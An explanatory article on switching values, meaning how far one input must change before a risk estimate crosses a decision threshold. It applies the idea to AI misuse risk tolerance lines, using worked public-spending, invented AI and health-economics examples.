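# Switching values: how wrong an input must be before an AI risk estimate crosses a tolerance line

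## Risk estimates, tolerance lines and switching values

A switching value is the value that one input to a calculation must reach to change the decision based on that calculation. Economists use switching values to test public spending plans. If a project stops being worthwhile once its cost passes a certain figure, that figure is the switching value of the cost. Health economists test medical treatments in much the same way, under a different name. The idea is now relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers and some AI developers try to quantify the harm a new model could cause, and somebody must then judge whether the estimate is low enough to release the model.

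Many of the inputs to AI risk estimates are informed guesses. Should a reviewer who checks a developer's estimate report the estimate itself, how wrong each input would have to be before the decision changed, or both?

### How a risk model produces an estimate

A risk model combines several inputs into an estimate of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out one for the misuse of AI. It has four main inputs: the number of people or groups who try a given kind of attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives the expected harm per year. The probability of success usually breaks down further, because an attacker must complete a series of steps and can fail at any of them.

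Each input gets two values. The first assumes that attackers make little or no use of AI. For the second, experts estimate how the input would change if attackers had a model able to solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The difference between the two resulting risk estimates is the risk the AI adds. Researchers call the AI's contribution "uplift", which in its narrow sense means how much using a model raises a person's chance of success.

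Experts give a best guess for each input, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges and produces a spread of possible harm figures. Analysts have to reduce this spread to one number, the central estimate. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's manual for judging spending proposals, defines a central estimate as the most likely value, but also allows analysts to use the expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.

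Whether an AI risk estimate crosses a tolerance line can depend on whether the mean or the median is used. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Nine security experts supplied the inputs for one of them, which covers ransomware aimed at smaller firms. The simulated results were so skewed that at least three quarters of them were below the mean. If the limit on acceptable harm fell between the median and the mean, the same model would pass on the median and fail on the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

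### Tolerance lines

Deciding whether an estimated harm is too high requires a tolerance line, the level of risk above which a model may not be deployed without further measures. Older industries have had such lines for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. For AI, researchers and lawmakers have so far only proposed figures.

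A tolerance line must also specify which risks it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to set three separate limits, each of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total allowed risk about the same. An AI risk estimate that covers only one kind of attack will look misleadingly small beside a line meant for every kind. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would normally count only the increase that the AI causes. They would measure that increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

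A developer estimates the risk and compares it with the tolerance line. If the estimate is above the line, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again. The margin ratio is the tolerance line divided by the estimated risk. With a ratio of 5, the true risk would reach the line if it were five times the estimate.

### Limits on what a model can do

AI developers have mostly written capability limits instead, which describe what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards and need not mention harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that three leading companies had in force in mid-2026. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks covers a model that can, for instance, automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, regardless of how many attacks would follow or what they would cost. Google DeepMind's wording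 refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having settled on a limit.

Capability limits are popular because a company can test what a model does far more easily than it can predict how many people the model will harm. But harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get hold of the model, and how good the defences are. Two capability limits that look equally strict may therefore allow quite different amounts of risk.

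Koessler and colleagues distinguished two ways to use a risk limit. A developer can use it directly, comparing a model's estimated risk with the limit before release to inform the decision about that model. The developer can also use it indirectly, to help set capability limits. It picks an acceptable level of risk, builds a risk model, finds the capability level at which the modelled risk would exceed the acceptable level, and writes that capability level into its policy as the trigger for safeguards. The developer then bases day-to-day decisions on capability tests.

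They prefer the indirect use for now, and in both cases they want risk estimates to inform decisions, not determine them. Past incidents are few, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. A line fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to find less risk. Their remedies include outside assessors, and separate assessors for separate steps of an attack.

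The indirect route is in effect a switching value calculation, because the capability limit it produces is the value of one input at which modelled harm reaches the tolerance line. Errors in the other inputs therefore carry over into the limit. If the risk model assumes too few attackers, the capability limit will be too lax, however good the tests are. Anterola and colleagues avoid this dependence in their own proposal for cyberattacks. They would require stronger safeguards as soon as an AI model can complete a simulated 32-step intrusion at all, and they say this trigger would stand even if their harm figures changed.

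### Option Willow

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) gives a clear worked example of a switching value, though it isn't about AI. The document is a companion to the Green Book, the guidance UK departments must follow for significant spending. Its example, Option Willow, is an imaginary plan to improve a public service. Willow needs £2.0 million at the start, followed by five years of running costs, which cover wages, equipment and environmental costs. Once inflation is removed and later years are discounted, the benefits come to £3.540 million and the running costs to £0.958 million. Subtracting all costs from the benefits leaves a net social value of about £0.58 million, so Willow is worth doing.

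How much could the initial investment rise before that stopped being true? HM Treasury defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to take for the option to stop being value for money, which here means a net value of zero. An analyst can find it by typing numbers into a spreadsheet until the total hits zero, or by rearranging the sum:

switching value = benefits − all other costs = £3.540 million − £0.958 million = £2.582 million.

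The investment could grow by £582,000, or 29%.

The same calculation works for every other input in these tables. In one test, the Treasury raises equipment costs by 20% in each year, and the net value falls by £75,000. At that rate, equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to use up the whole £582,000. Only the investment figure below is the Treasury's own result; the others come from simple arithmetic on its tables.

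| Input | Figure in the plan | Switching value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits (present value) | £3.540 million | £2.958 million | −16% |
| Initial investment | £2.000 million | £2.582 million | +29% |
| Wages in year 1 | £90,000 | about £219,000 | +143% |
| Equipment in year 1 | £80,000 | about £204,000 | +155% |
| Environmental costs in year 1 | £40,000 | about £172,000 | +329% |

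In each row, one input changes and the others stay fixed, while running costs still grow each year at the rates in the plan. A 1% error in the investment costs Willow £20,000, compared with less than £4,000 for a 1% error in equipment. A reviewer with only one afternoon would do better to spend it on the benefits and the investment.

### Whether 29% is a lot

Whether 29% is a safe margin depends on how far investment costs usually stray from the plan, which has been recorded for public works. Planners are systematically too hopeful (optimism bias), and the Green Book requires them to correct for this with explicit adjustments, preferably based on their own organisation's past errors. Where that evidence is missing, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* supplies standard percentages, taken from a 2002 study of past projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The upper adjustment to capital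 costs is 24% for standard buildings, 44% for standard civil engineering, 66% for non-standard civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects, which include new software.

The word "upper" is misleading here, because these figures are average overruns for past projects at the outline business case stage. Some projects therefore did worse, and the Treasury warns that the figures are not the highest possible values.

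The 66% also appears among the Treasury's worked examples, but it should not be compared with Willow's 29% because it belongs to a different imaginary project, an infrastructure scheme called Option Spruce, whose budget rises from £100 million to £166 million. The Treasury does not specify what Willow's £2.0 million would buy, and the result depends on it. If the money went on an ordinary office building, an average overrun would raise the bill to £2.48 million and Willow would narrowly pass. Willow would fail if the money went on an ordinary road, which would bring the bill to £2.88 million, or a new computer system, which would bring it to £6 million.

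The £2.0 million in the example has not been corrected for optimism. An analyst who had already added 24% would start from £2.48 million, and the remaining room would be only 4%. Comparing that 4% with the 24% again would count the same bias twice. The analyst would instead need to know how much past projects varied around their average, which the average alone does not show.

Willow's equipment costs are yearly running costs, so the 200% for equipment projects, which concerns capital spending, does not apply to them. Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend a percentage for most running costs, or for benefits that fall short. Where no other evidence exists, HM Treasury tells planners to check the switching values and ask how likely costs are to rise that far. This is sensible advice, but planners in that position lack the past record they need to judge the likelihood.

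### Words with two meanings

"Threshold" causes the most confusion. In AI papers it usually means a limit on the result or on the model's abilities, so a "risk threshold" is a tolerance line and a "capability threshold" is a capability limit. In health economics it can mean the switching value. YHEC's *Sensitivity analysis* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy, describes "threshold" analysis as a search for the input value at which the decision would change. Other writers call the switching value a break-even value.

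"Uplift" can mean what an AI model adds to an attacker's chances, but HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), the web page that introduces the optimism bias tables, uses it for a percentage added to a planned cost or duration.

### What a reviewer of an AI estimate has to work with

Anterola and colleagues offer an AI counterpart to Willow, though they do not use the term switching value. They estimate that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would increase global cybercrime losses by about $68 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law that concerns single incidents, which they use only as a rough benchmark. Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to restrict access until effective exposure was about 1.5% of its level under public access to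 reduce the added losses to $1 billion.

An auditor can try to find out whether identity checks, monitoring and protection against stolen accounts keep out all but 1.5% of the exposure, but cannot audit $68 billion of harm that has not happened. Anterola and colleagues note that some of the data needed to check the safeguards may not exist in public. The 1.5% is also uncertain because it rests on their assumption that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, and the source of that figure gives a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm is proportional to this baseline, so the 1.5% would become about 7% at the low end of the range and about 0.7% at the high end.

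There is also no study like Mott MacDonald's that shows how far AI risk estimates usually miss. The nearest substitute is disagreement between estimators. Murray and colleagues ran their ransomware model with figures from human experts and again with figures from language models acting as experts. The resulting increases in total risk differed in places by more than a factor of ten. A margin ratio of 5 is not obviously large compared with a gap of that size.

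## Calculating the switching value of a single input

Option Willow stopped being worthwhile when its net value hit zero. For an AI risk estimate the end point is the tolerance line instead, but the method is the same. An analyst writes the risk R as a function of the inputs, sets R equal to the line T, keeps every input but one at its central value, and solves for the input that remains:

f(x₁, …, xᵢ*, …, xₙ) = T

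The solution, xᵢ*, is the switching value of input i. Health economists call this calculation deterministic threshold analysis. It is deterministic because the other inputs are held fixed, even though they are uncertain too.

### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real AI model. A developer wants to release a model that could help somebody cause one particular kind of catastrophe. Each year there are 20 actors capable of attempting it. Each has a 0.1 chance of trying to use the model, and anyone who tries has a 0.02 chance of getting past the safeguards. For those who get past, the uplift in the chance of causing the catastrophe is 0.005. The estimate is therefore

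R = 20 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000 a year. (Strictly, this is the expected number of extra catastrophes, but at such low values it is practically the same as the probability of one.) The tolerance line is 1 in 1,000 a year, so the margin ratio is 5.

Pieters, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis*, describe three ways to find a switching value. The quickest is algebra, as with Willow. For the number of actors,

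N* = T ÷ (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.005) = 0.001 ÷ 0.00001 = 100.

The same rearrangement gives the other three.

| Input | Central value | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors per year | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that each tries to use the model | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Uplift | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The second way is to draw a graph. The analyst calculates the risk at several values of one input (Pieters and colleagues suggest five to ten), plots the results, and reads off where the curve crosses the tolerance line. In this example, each graph would be a straight line through zero.

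The third method is trial and error, which suits risk models that exist only as simulations, with no formula to rearrange. Suppose the tolerance line is a risk of 0.001. The analyst tries an uplift of 0.01 and gets a risk of 0.0004, which is too low, then tries 0.05 and gets 0.002, which is too high. The analyst then tries the midpoint, 0.03, and gets 0.0012, which is still too high. The midpoint of 0.01 and 0.03 is 0.02, which gives 0.0008, too low. The next midpoint, 0.025, gives exactly 0.001. Each step halves the range that can contain the answer, so the analyst seldom needs more than a couple of dozen runs, even with an awkward model.

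A regulator can set requirements for safeguards in the same way as capability limits. If the other three inputs are right, it could tell this developer that no more than 10% of attempts may get past the safeguards. Engineers use a similar comparison to set targets for industrial safety equipment. One measure they use is the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade of reliability. In *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), the tolerable level of risk depends on how severe the consequences would be.

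### Why every input has the same ratio

All four switching values in the table are five times the central value. If R is a pure product and each input appears in it once, then multiplying any input by some factor multiplies R by the same factor. It follows that

xᵢ* ÷ xᵢ = T ÷ R

for every input. Willow's inputs had different margins because its costs and benefits are added and subtracted.

So in a product model, a reviewer cannot use the margin ratio to identify the weakest input, and the table's four results amount to one finding. To rank the inputs, the reviewer needs outside evidence of how far each is likely to be wrong, as with Willow's investment costs. For example, if counts of capable actors are rarely off by more than a factor of two, 100 actors is a remote possibility, but an uplift of 0.025 is quite possible if estimates of uplift are often off by a factor of ten.

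The condition that each input appears only once matters because a smaller error in a repeated input is enough to reach the line. If an attacker had to get past the same safeguards on two separate occasions, with the same chance each time, the risk would depend on the square of that chance. The chance would then need to rise only by a factor of √5, about 2.2, to reach the line. In general, an input raised to the power k has a ratio of m^(1/k), where m is the margin ratio.

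The room for error shrinks much further when an input acts through an exponent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a cap on the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI, with the productivity of safety research as the unknown input. The scenario's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without any protection, the scenario's most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the productivity that fits those judgments, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to do this. Development may last no more than 30 months, because a rival could overtake a slower lab. The switching value is therefore 17.2 divided by 30, or about 0.57 times the assumed productivity, and below it the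 lab could not meet the cap in time.

On Gan's figures, a lab that spent all 30 months on safety research at the assumed productivity would reduce the danger to about a twentieth of the cap, a margin ratio of 20. A 43% shortfall in productivity would eliminate that margin. The remaining 0.57 of the assumed productivity is a bare minimum, since a lab must spend some computing power on development. A schedule that Gan shows is workable, with safety research first and development afterwards, needs productivity about 21% above that minimum, or roughly 0.69 of the assumed value.

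### When risks add up

Real estimates are rarely a single product. Murray and colleagues build a separate model for each attack scenario, choosing a manageable set from the 560 combinations that their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow. An estimate that covers several scenarios is a sum of products, so the ratio between an input's switching value and its original value is no longer the same for every input.

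For example, suppose the invented developer also faces a 0.06 chance each year that a capable group steals the model and runs it without safeguards, with the same uplift of 0.005. Theft adds 0.06 × 0.005 = 0.0003, which raises the total risk to 0.0005 and lowers the margin ratio to 2.

| Input | Central value | Switching value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 0.005 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| Chance of theft | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2.7 |
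| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Chance that each actor tries | 0.1 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Capable actors per year | 20 | 70 | 3.5 |

Uplift multiplies both routes to catastrophe, so it keeps the overall ratio of 2. The others affect only one route and have more room. If a route makes up a share w of the total risk, an input that appears once in that route and nowhere else can grow by a factor of

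1 + (m − 1) ÷ w

before the total reaches the line. For the safeguards, w is 0.4, which gives 1 + 1 ÷ 0.4 = 3.5. Here the ratios do tell a reviewer something about where to look first, though likely errors still matter as much as before.

The switching value for the safeguards has also fallen, from 0.10 to 0.07, even though nobody has learned anything new about them, because theft now takes up part of the tolerated risk. Any danger missing from the model takes up part of it too, without anyone noticing. If the chance of theft were 0.25, theft alone would put the risk at 0.00125, which is above the line even with perfect safeguards. Solving for the safeguards' switching value would then give a negative probability.

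### Inputs with no switching value, and inputs with two

The algebra can also give impossible answers for pure products. If the regulator in the four-input example had set the line at 3 in 1,000, the margin ratio would be 15, and the calculated switching value for the chance that each actor tries would be 1.5. A probability cannot exceed 1. Even if all 20 actors tried every year, the risk would be only 2 in 1,000, so this input has no switching value. Pieters and colleagues tell analysts to check that an algebraic answer lies within the input's plausible range, which would catch this case. A reviewer should report that there is no switching value rather than leave the cell blank, because it means that no error in this input alone could change the decision.

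A measure from safety engineering gives a quick test of whether an input has a switching value. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) applies it to drone flights under the name "risk achievement worth". The analyst assumes that one feature fails all the time, recalculates the risk, and divides it by the present risk. If the result is smaller than the margin ratio, the input has no switching value. If the invented developer's safeguards always failed, the risk would be 0.01, or 50 times the estimate. If every actor tried, it would be ten times the estimate. Both inputs therefore have a switching value at a margin ratio of 5, but only the safeguards have one at a ratio of 15. The test doesn't help with the number of actors, because that number has no obvious ceiling.

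Other inputs have more than one switching value, because the risk or the decision changes and then changes back as the input rises. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait before launching an AI far more capable than themselves, if safety work makes the launch less dangerous over time. When safety work progresses very fast, a short wait is enough. When it progresses very slowly, waiting barely reduces the danger while people keep dying of ordinary causes, so an early launch again comes out best unless the initial danger is extreme. A long delay is justified only at rates in between. As the rate of progress rises, the decision on whether to wait several years therefore changes from no to yes, then back to no.

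Software can miss a decision that flips and then flips back as an input changes. *Threshold analysis*, a manual page for TreeAge's decision-analysis program, explains that the program divides the input's range into intervals and compares the best option at the two ends of each. If both flips fall inside one interval, the best option is the same at both ends and the program reports no threshold. Smaller intervals make this less likely, but according to the page, even 100 of them would not rule it out. The graph is therefore worth drawing even when the algebra or the search has already produced an answer.

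### The same margin in different words

In the invented example, the safeguards stop 98% of attempts, and the switching value is 90%. A fall from 98% to 90% would raise failures fivefold, from 2 in every 100 attempts to 10.

Percentage points make the inputs harder to compare. The risk reaches the line when the safeguards move by 8 points, the uplift by 2, or the chance that an actor tries by 40, although each is a fivefold change. A developer who wants the safeguards to look robust can accurately say that failures would have to quintuple, while a critic can just as accurately say that a slip of 8 points is enough. A reviewer does best to give the failure rate next to the success rate, and to use the same kind of figure for every input in a table.

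### Counting the benefits

A fixed tolerance line does not account for the AI model's benefits. Gan deliberately reports risk and lost benefit separately, without converting one into the other, and leaves the reader to decide whether the trade is a good one. At the lowest productivity for which the safety-first schedule works, one version of the schedule leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main scenario, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

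The alternative is to weigh them. If deployment brings a benefit B, and a catastrophe with probability p would cause a loss L, then deployment is worthwhile as long as B is greater than p × L. The break-even probability is

p* = B ÷ L.

Suppose the invented model would bring $5 billion of benefits a year and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Then p* is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The estimate of 2 in 10,000 still passes, but the margin ratio falls from 5 to 2.5, and the switching value for getting past the safeguards falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The benefit and the loss are now inputs too, with their own switching values. Deployment would stop being worthwhile if the benefit were below $2 billion or the loss above $25 trillion. If somebody persuaded the reviewer that the benefit was $10 billion, the acceptable risk would double. Developers have an interest in making that case, which is one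 argument for a tolerance line that does not depend on the benefits.

Several economists and philosophers have calculated break-even probabilities for the extreme case, human extinction. In these calculations, L is the whole future that people would have had with AI, and B is how much better that future is than the one without AI.

Bostrom's simplest model counts only years of life for people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. The gain is 1,360 years, so p* is 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, p* would be 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. At p*, life expectancy is the same with or without superintelligence. This does not mean that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable, because the calculation gives no weight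 to future generations and values a person's thousandth year of life as much as their next one.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everybody. In the model, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, and the coefficient of risk aversion sets how fast it loses its value. With a coefficient of 2, total welfare is 325 without AI and about 341.7 with it, in the model's own units, so the break-even probability of extinction is 16.7 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. It is 35% with a coefficient close to 1, and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the 4.9% would rise to 29%, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, do not lose their value as people get richer.

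Jones also has a simpler model in which the AI poses a risk of extinction in every year that people use it. The switching value for that annual risk is the growth rate divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses a growth rate of 10% and a value of six, which gives a switching value of about 1.7% a year. With a coefficient of 1 and an annual risk of 1%, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2%, the best policy is never to start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". A central estimate of 1% or 2% alone would not have shown how close the decision was.

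The benefit also depends on what would happen without the AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's work to include economic growth from other sources and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower figures. With growth of 30% a year under AI, a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion coefficient of 1.5, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction, so the percentage in the text is a hundred times too small.) With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000.

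Some of Growiec and Prettner's inputs have no switching value. In one set of calculations, they fix the risk of immediate extinction at 3 in 100,000 and solve for the probability of a second danger, an AI that behaves well for 50 years and then kills everyone. With a coefficient of 2, there is no solution because the first risk alone is more than the planner would accept. There is also no solution with a coefficient of 1, a 5% discount rate and growth of 10% or more, because the planner would go ahead even if extinction after 50 years were certain.

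Part of the gap between these limits and Jones's comes from an assumption about how far present consumption is above subsistence. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive. Their table implies that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, wellbeing is already so close to the model's upper limit that even explosive growth adds almost nothing, so hardly any risk is worth taking for it. If present consumption were 47 times the minimum, the same formula would give a break-even probability of about 9% instead of 0.28%.

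## Switching values when the other inputs are uncertain

The switching value of 0.10 for the safeguard failure rate assumes exactly 20 capable actors, a 0.1 chance that each one tries, and an uplift of 0.005. Because those three figures are uncertain, an analyst can instead vary them over their plausible ranges and find the failure rate at which the average risk reaches the tolerance line. Health economists call this probabilistic threshold analysis, and it can give a switching value several times lower than the one calculated from fixed inputs.

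Fixing the other inputs at their averages can change a switching value, because the average result of a calculation is not always the result of using average inputs. Suppose an attacker has to get past the same safeguards twice, and the chance of success is the same both times, either 0.01 or 0.03 with equal probability. The average chance is 0.02, and 0.02 squared is 0.0004. But the two possible results are 0.0001 and 0.0009, which average 0.0005. An analyst who fixed the chance at 0.02 would underestimate the risk by a fifth and set the switching values of the other inputs 25% too high.

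### Net benefit

Health economists compare treatments by their net benefit, which expresses health and money in the same units. Compared with current care,

net benefit = λ × ΔE − ΔC,

where ΔE is the extra health a treatment brings, ΔC is its extra cost, and λ is the most the health system will pay for one unit of health. A common unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. If λ is $800, a campaign that prevents 1,000 DALYs at an extra cost of $500,000 has a net benefit of $300,000.

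When the inputs are uncertain, so is the net benefit, and the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected net benefit. McCabe and colleagues (2020) observe that real decisions rarely rest on that figure alone. Officials also ask whether an input could take a value that would change the best choice. The best choice changes at the value where two options tie for the highest expected net benefit. For an AI model, the options are to release it or hold it back, and the decision changes where the expected risk equals the tolerance line.

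### From fixed inputs to simulation

Pieters and colleagues compare three methods. The first is deterministic threshold analysis, with the other inputs fixed at their means. They consider this sound if the model is linear and the inputs are uncorrelated.

Two-level Monte Carlo simulation, which they treat as the gold standard, needs neither condition:

1. Draw a set of values for the input of interest and sort them from low to high.
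2. For each value, draw thousands of combinations of the other inputs, using the distribution they would have if that value were true.
3. Run the model on every combination and average the net benefit of each option.
4. Note which option has the highest average at each value.
5. Where the best option changes between two neighbouring values, take the midpoint.

Testing a thousand values of an input, with 10,000 combinations of the other inputs for each, would take ten million model runs. Pieters and colleagues had a slow model, so they tried only seven values at a time, with 10,000 combinations each, and narrowed the range until they had the switching value to three decimal places.

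Their own proposal, a regression, works from a single simulation:

1. Draw all the inputs together, say 10,000 times, and run the model once for each draw.
2. Plot the net benefit of each option against the input of interest. The points form a cloud, because the other inputs vary as well.
3. Fit a smooth curve through each cloud. Pieters and colleagues use a generalized additive model, which here joins short sections of cubic curves end to end and penalises needless wiggles.
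4. Find where the highest curve changes from one option's to another's.

The height of a curve at any point estimates the average over all the other inputs, which the two-level method calculates by brute force. The analyst can check how firm the answer is by resampling the 10,000 results a thousand times and repeating the fit each time, a procedure called the bootstrap. Murray and colleagues already end their AI risk method with a Monte Carlo simulation of this kind. Anyone who kept the draws could find probabilistic switching values without rerunning the risk model.

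### Typhoid vaccination in Uganda

Pieters and colleagues tested all three methods on a published model of typhoid vaccination. For Uganda, with λ at $800, they compared no vaccination with two programmes. Both programmes vaccinate infants at nine months and add a catch-up campaign, which covers children up to age 5 in one and up to age 15 in the other. The input of interest was the probability that a typhoid patient needs hospital treatment. The table gives the probability above which each programme becomes the best choice.

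| Programme | Deterministic | Two-level | Regression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up to age 5 | none | 0.060 | 0.061 (0.058–0.064) |
| Catch-up to age 15 | 0.092 | 0.074 | 0.072 (0.069–0.075) |

Under the deterministic method, the smaller campaign is never the best choice, and vaccination is not worthwhile until the probability reaches 0.092. The model's mean estimate of that probability was 0.061, so an official who had only the deterministic result would think hospital cases had to be about 50% more common before vaccination was worthwhile. The other two methods give a switching value almost equal to the mean estimate.

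Pieters and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the deterministic method on a nonlinear model. They tested only one model, which shows that the method can fail but not how often. The error also varied. In Cambodia, with λ at $100, the deterministic and two-level methods both gave 0.083 for the larger campaign, but the smaller campaign was again missing from the deterministic results.

Regression took about half a second and two-level simulation took three or four minutes, which made regression 430 times faster. That comparison excludes the bootstrap, which took more than three minutes, and the time needed to generate the simulation sample. The 430-fold figure is fair if the sample already exists, but an analyst starting without one would need 10,000 model runs for regression and 70,000 for the two-level method, so regression would be closer to seven times faster.

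Regression can also find switching values that mean little. For the length of a patient's illness in Uganda, it gave a switching value of 0.033 years, or 12 days, but two-level simulation found none. The 95% interval covered almost the whole plausible range, and only 98 of the 1,000 bootstrap samples produced the same number of switching values as the original. Pieters and colleagues advise against interpreting such a result.

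Goda and Yamada (2021), in *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty*, object that two-level simulation and regression both depend on accurate estimates of the averages, and that neither has a theory of how quickly it converges. Their method starts with a guess at the switching value. For the invented developer's safeguards, it would draw the other three inputs once, calculate the risk, and lower the guess if the risk was above the line or raise it if the risk was below. It repeats this with ever smaller steps, and the guess settles at the value where the gap between the risk and the line averages zero. Halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

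*Introducing the Parameter Outcome Overview Plot*, from Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority, notes that sensitivity analyses are still often deterministic, which may hide important uncertainty.

### The invented example with uncertain inputs

Suppose the four values in the invented example are medians, so the true value of each input is as likely to be above its median as below it. Suppose also that each input has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it, and a few values are very high. The log standard deviation sets the width of the distribution. Suppose, finally, that the inputs are independent, so learning one would not change the analyst's estimates of the others.

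| Quantity | Median | Log standard deviation | 90% range, each way | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors per year | 20 | 0.5 | factor of 2.3 | 22.7 |
| Chance that each tries | 0.1 | 0.8 | factor of 3.7 | 0.138 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.02 | 1.2 | factor of 7.2 | 0.041 |
| Uplift | 0.005 | 1.4 | factor of 10 | 0.013 |
| Risk | 0.0002 | 2.07 | factor of 30 | 0.0017 |

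The last row follows from the others. When independent lognormal inputs multiply, the squares of their log standard deviations add up, here to 4.29, and the square root of 4.29 is 2.07. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation, so

mean risk = 0.0002 × e^(4.29/2) ≈ 0.0017.

(A lognormal quantity can exceed 1 and a probability can't, but capping the three probabilities at 1 would lower the mean by only about 1%.)

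The median risk is 2 in 10,000, below the line of 1 in 1,000, but the mean is 1.7 in 1,000, which is above it. There is a 78% chance that the true risk is below the line, but the remaining possibilities include some very large values, which raise the mean.

If the rule uses the mean, the switching value for the safeguards is the failure rate s at which the mean risk, averaged over the other three inputs, equals 0.001:

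s × 20 × 0.1 × 0.005 × e^((0.25 + 0.64 + 1.96)/2) = 0.001, so s ≈ 0.024.

The switching value for the failure rate was 0.10 when the other inputs stayed at their medians. With those inputs uncertain, it is only just above the median failure rate of 0.02. If testing established that the failure rate was exactly 0.02, the mean risk would drop to about 0.8 in 1,000 and the model would pass. It would pass even though testing had shown the safeguards to be no better than the developer's median estimate, because testing would also have ruled out the chance that they were much worse.

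The switching value for the number of actors is 13, below the median of 20. If we confirmed that there were exactly 20 actors, the mean risk would be 1.5 in 1,000, still above the tolerance line.

Goda and Yamada propose the decision switching probability, which is the chance that learning an input's exact value would change the decision. In their illustration, two inputs are about equally valuable to learn, but learning one has a 16% chance of changing the decision and learning the other has a 0.13% chance. In the invented example, the decision based on the mean is to hold the model back, so an input's decision switching probability is the chance that its true value is below its switching value.

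| Input | Median | Switching value (mean rule) | Decision switching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors per year | 20 | 13 | 21% |
| Chance that each tries | 0.1 | 0.081 | 39% |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.02 | 0.024 | 56% |
| Uplift | 0.005 | 0.0078 | 62% |

These probabilities give a reviewer a reason to check uplift and the safeguards first, which the four equal ratios from the deterministic method do not. But they depend on the widths in the earlier table, and somebody would have to judge those widths too for a real AI model.

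### When fixed inputs give the right answer

An analyst could have found the 0.024 without simulation. The other three inputs have means of 22.7, 0.138 and 0.0133, which multiply to about 0.0416, and dividing 0.001 by 0.0416 gives 0.024. This works because the mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means. It also works for a sum of products, such as the version of the example with theft, as long as no input multiplies itself. Pieters and colleagues' warning about the deterministic method therefore doesn't apply to the simplest AI risk models, provided the analyst fixes the inputs at their means.

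Fixing the other inputs at their medians gives a switching value of 0.10, which is four times too lenient for a rule based on the mean. This mistake is easy to make because experts asked for a best guess seldom give the mean of a skewed distribution. If they give the most likely value, the error is much larger. The most likely values of these four lognormal inputs multiply to about 3 in a million, and the mean risk is about 600 times higher.

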